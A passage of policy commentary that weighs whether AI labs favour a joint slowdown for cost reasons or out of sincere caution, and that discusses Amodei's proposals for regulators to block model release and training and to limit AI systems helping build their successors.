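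Labs could have a selfish reason to want a joint slowdown. Each one spends enormous sums to keep up with the others, and all of them would save money if they agreed to spend less. In most industries such an agreement would be illegal collusion, but a safety law would give them a legal way to do it. OpenAI's complaint that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards fits this explanation, but it would also fit a company that sincerely wants to be careful and fears being the only one.

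Anthropic is badly placed to profit from a slowdown, though, because it needs fast growth to pay for all the computing it has promised to buy. Amodei's proposals also go well beyond what a company would need if it only wanted to spend less on competing, which a cap on chips could achieve. He wants regulators to be able to block a model's release, and even its training or use inside a company, a power OpenAI had not wanted to give them in June. He also wants limits on how far AI systems may help build their successors, the process Good described in 1965.
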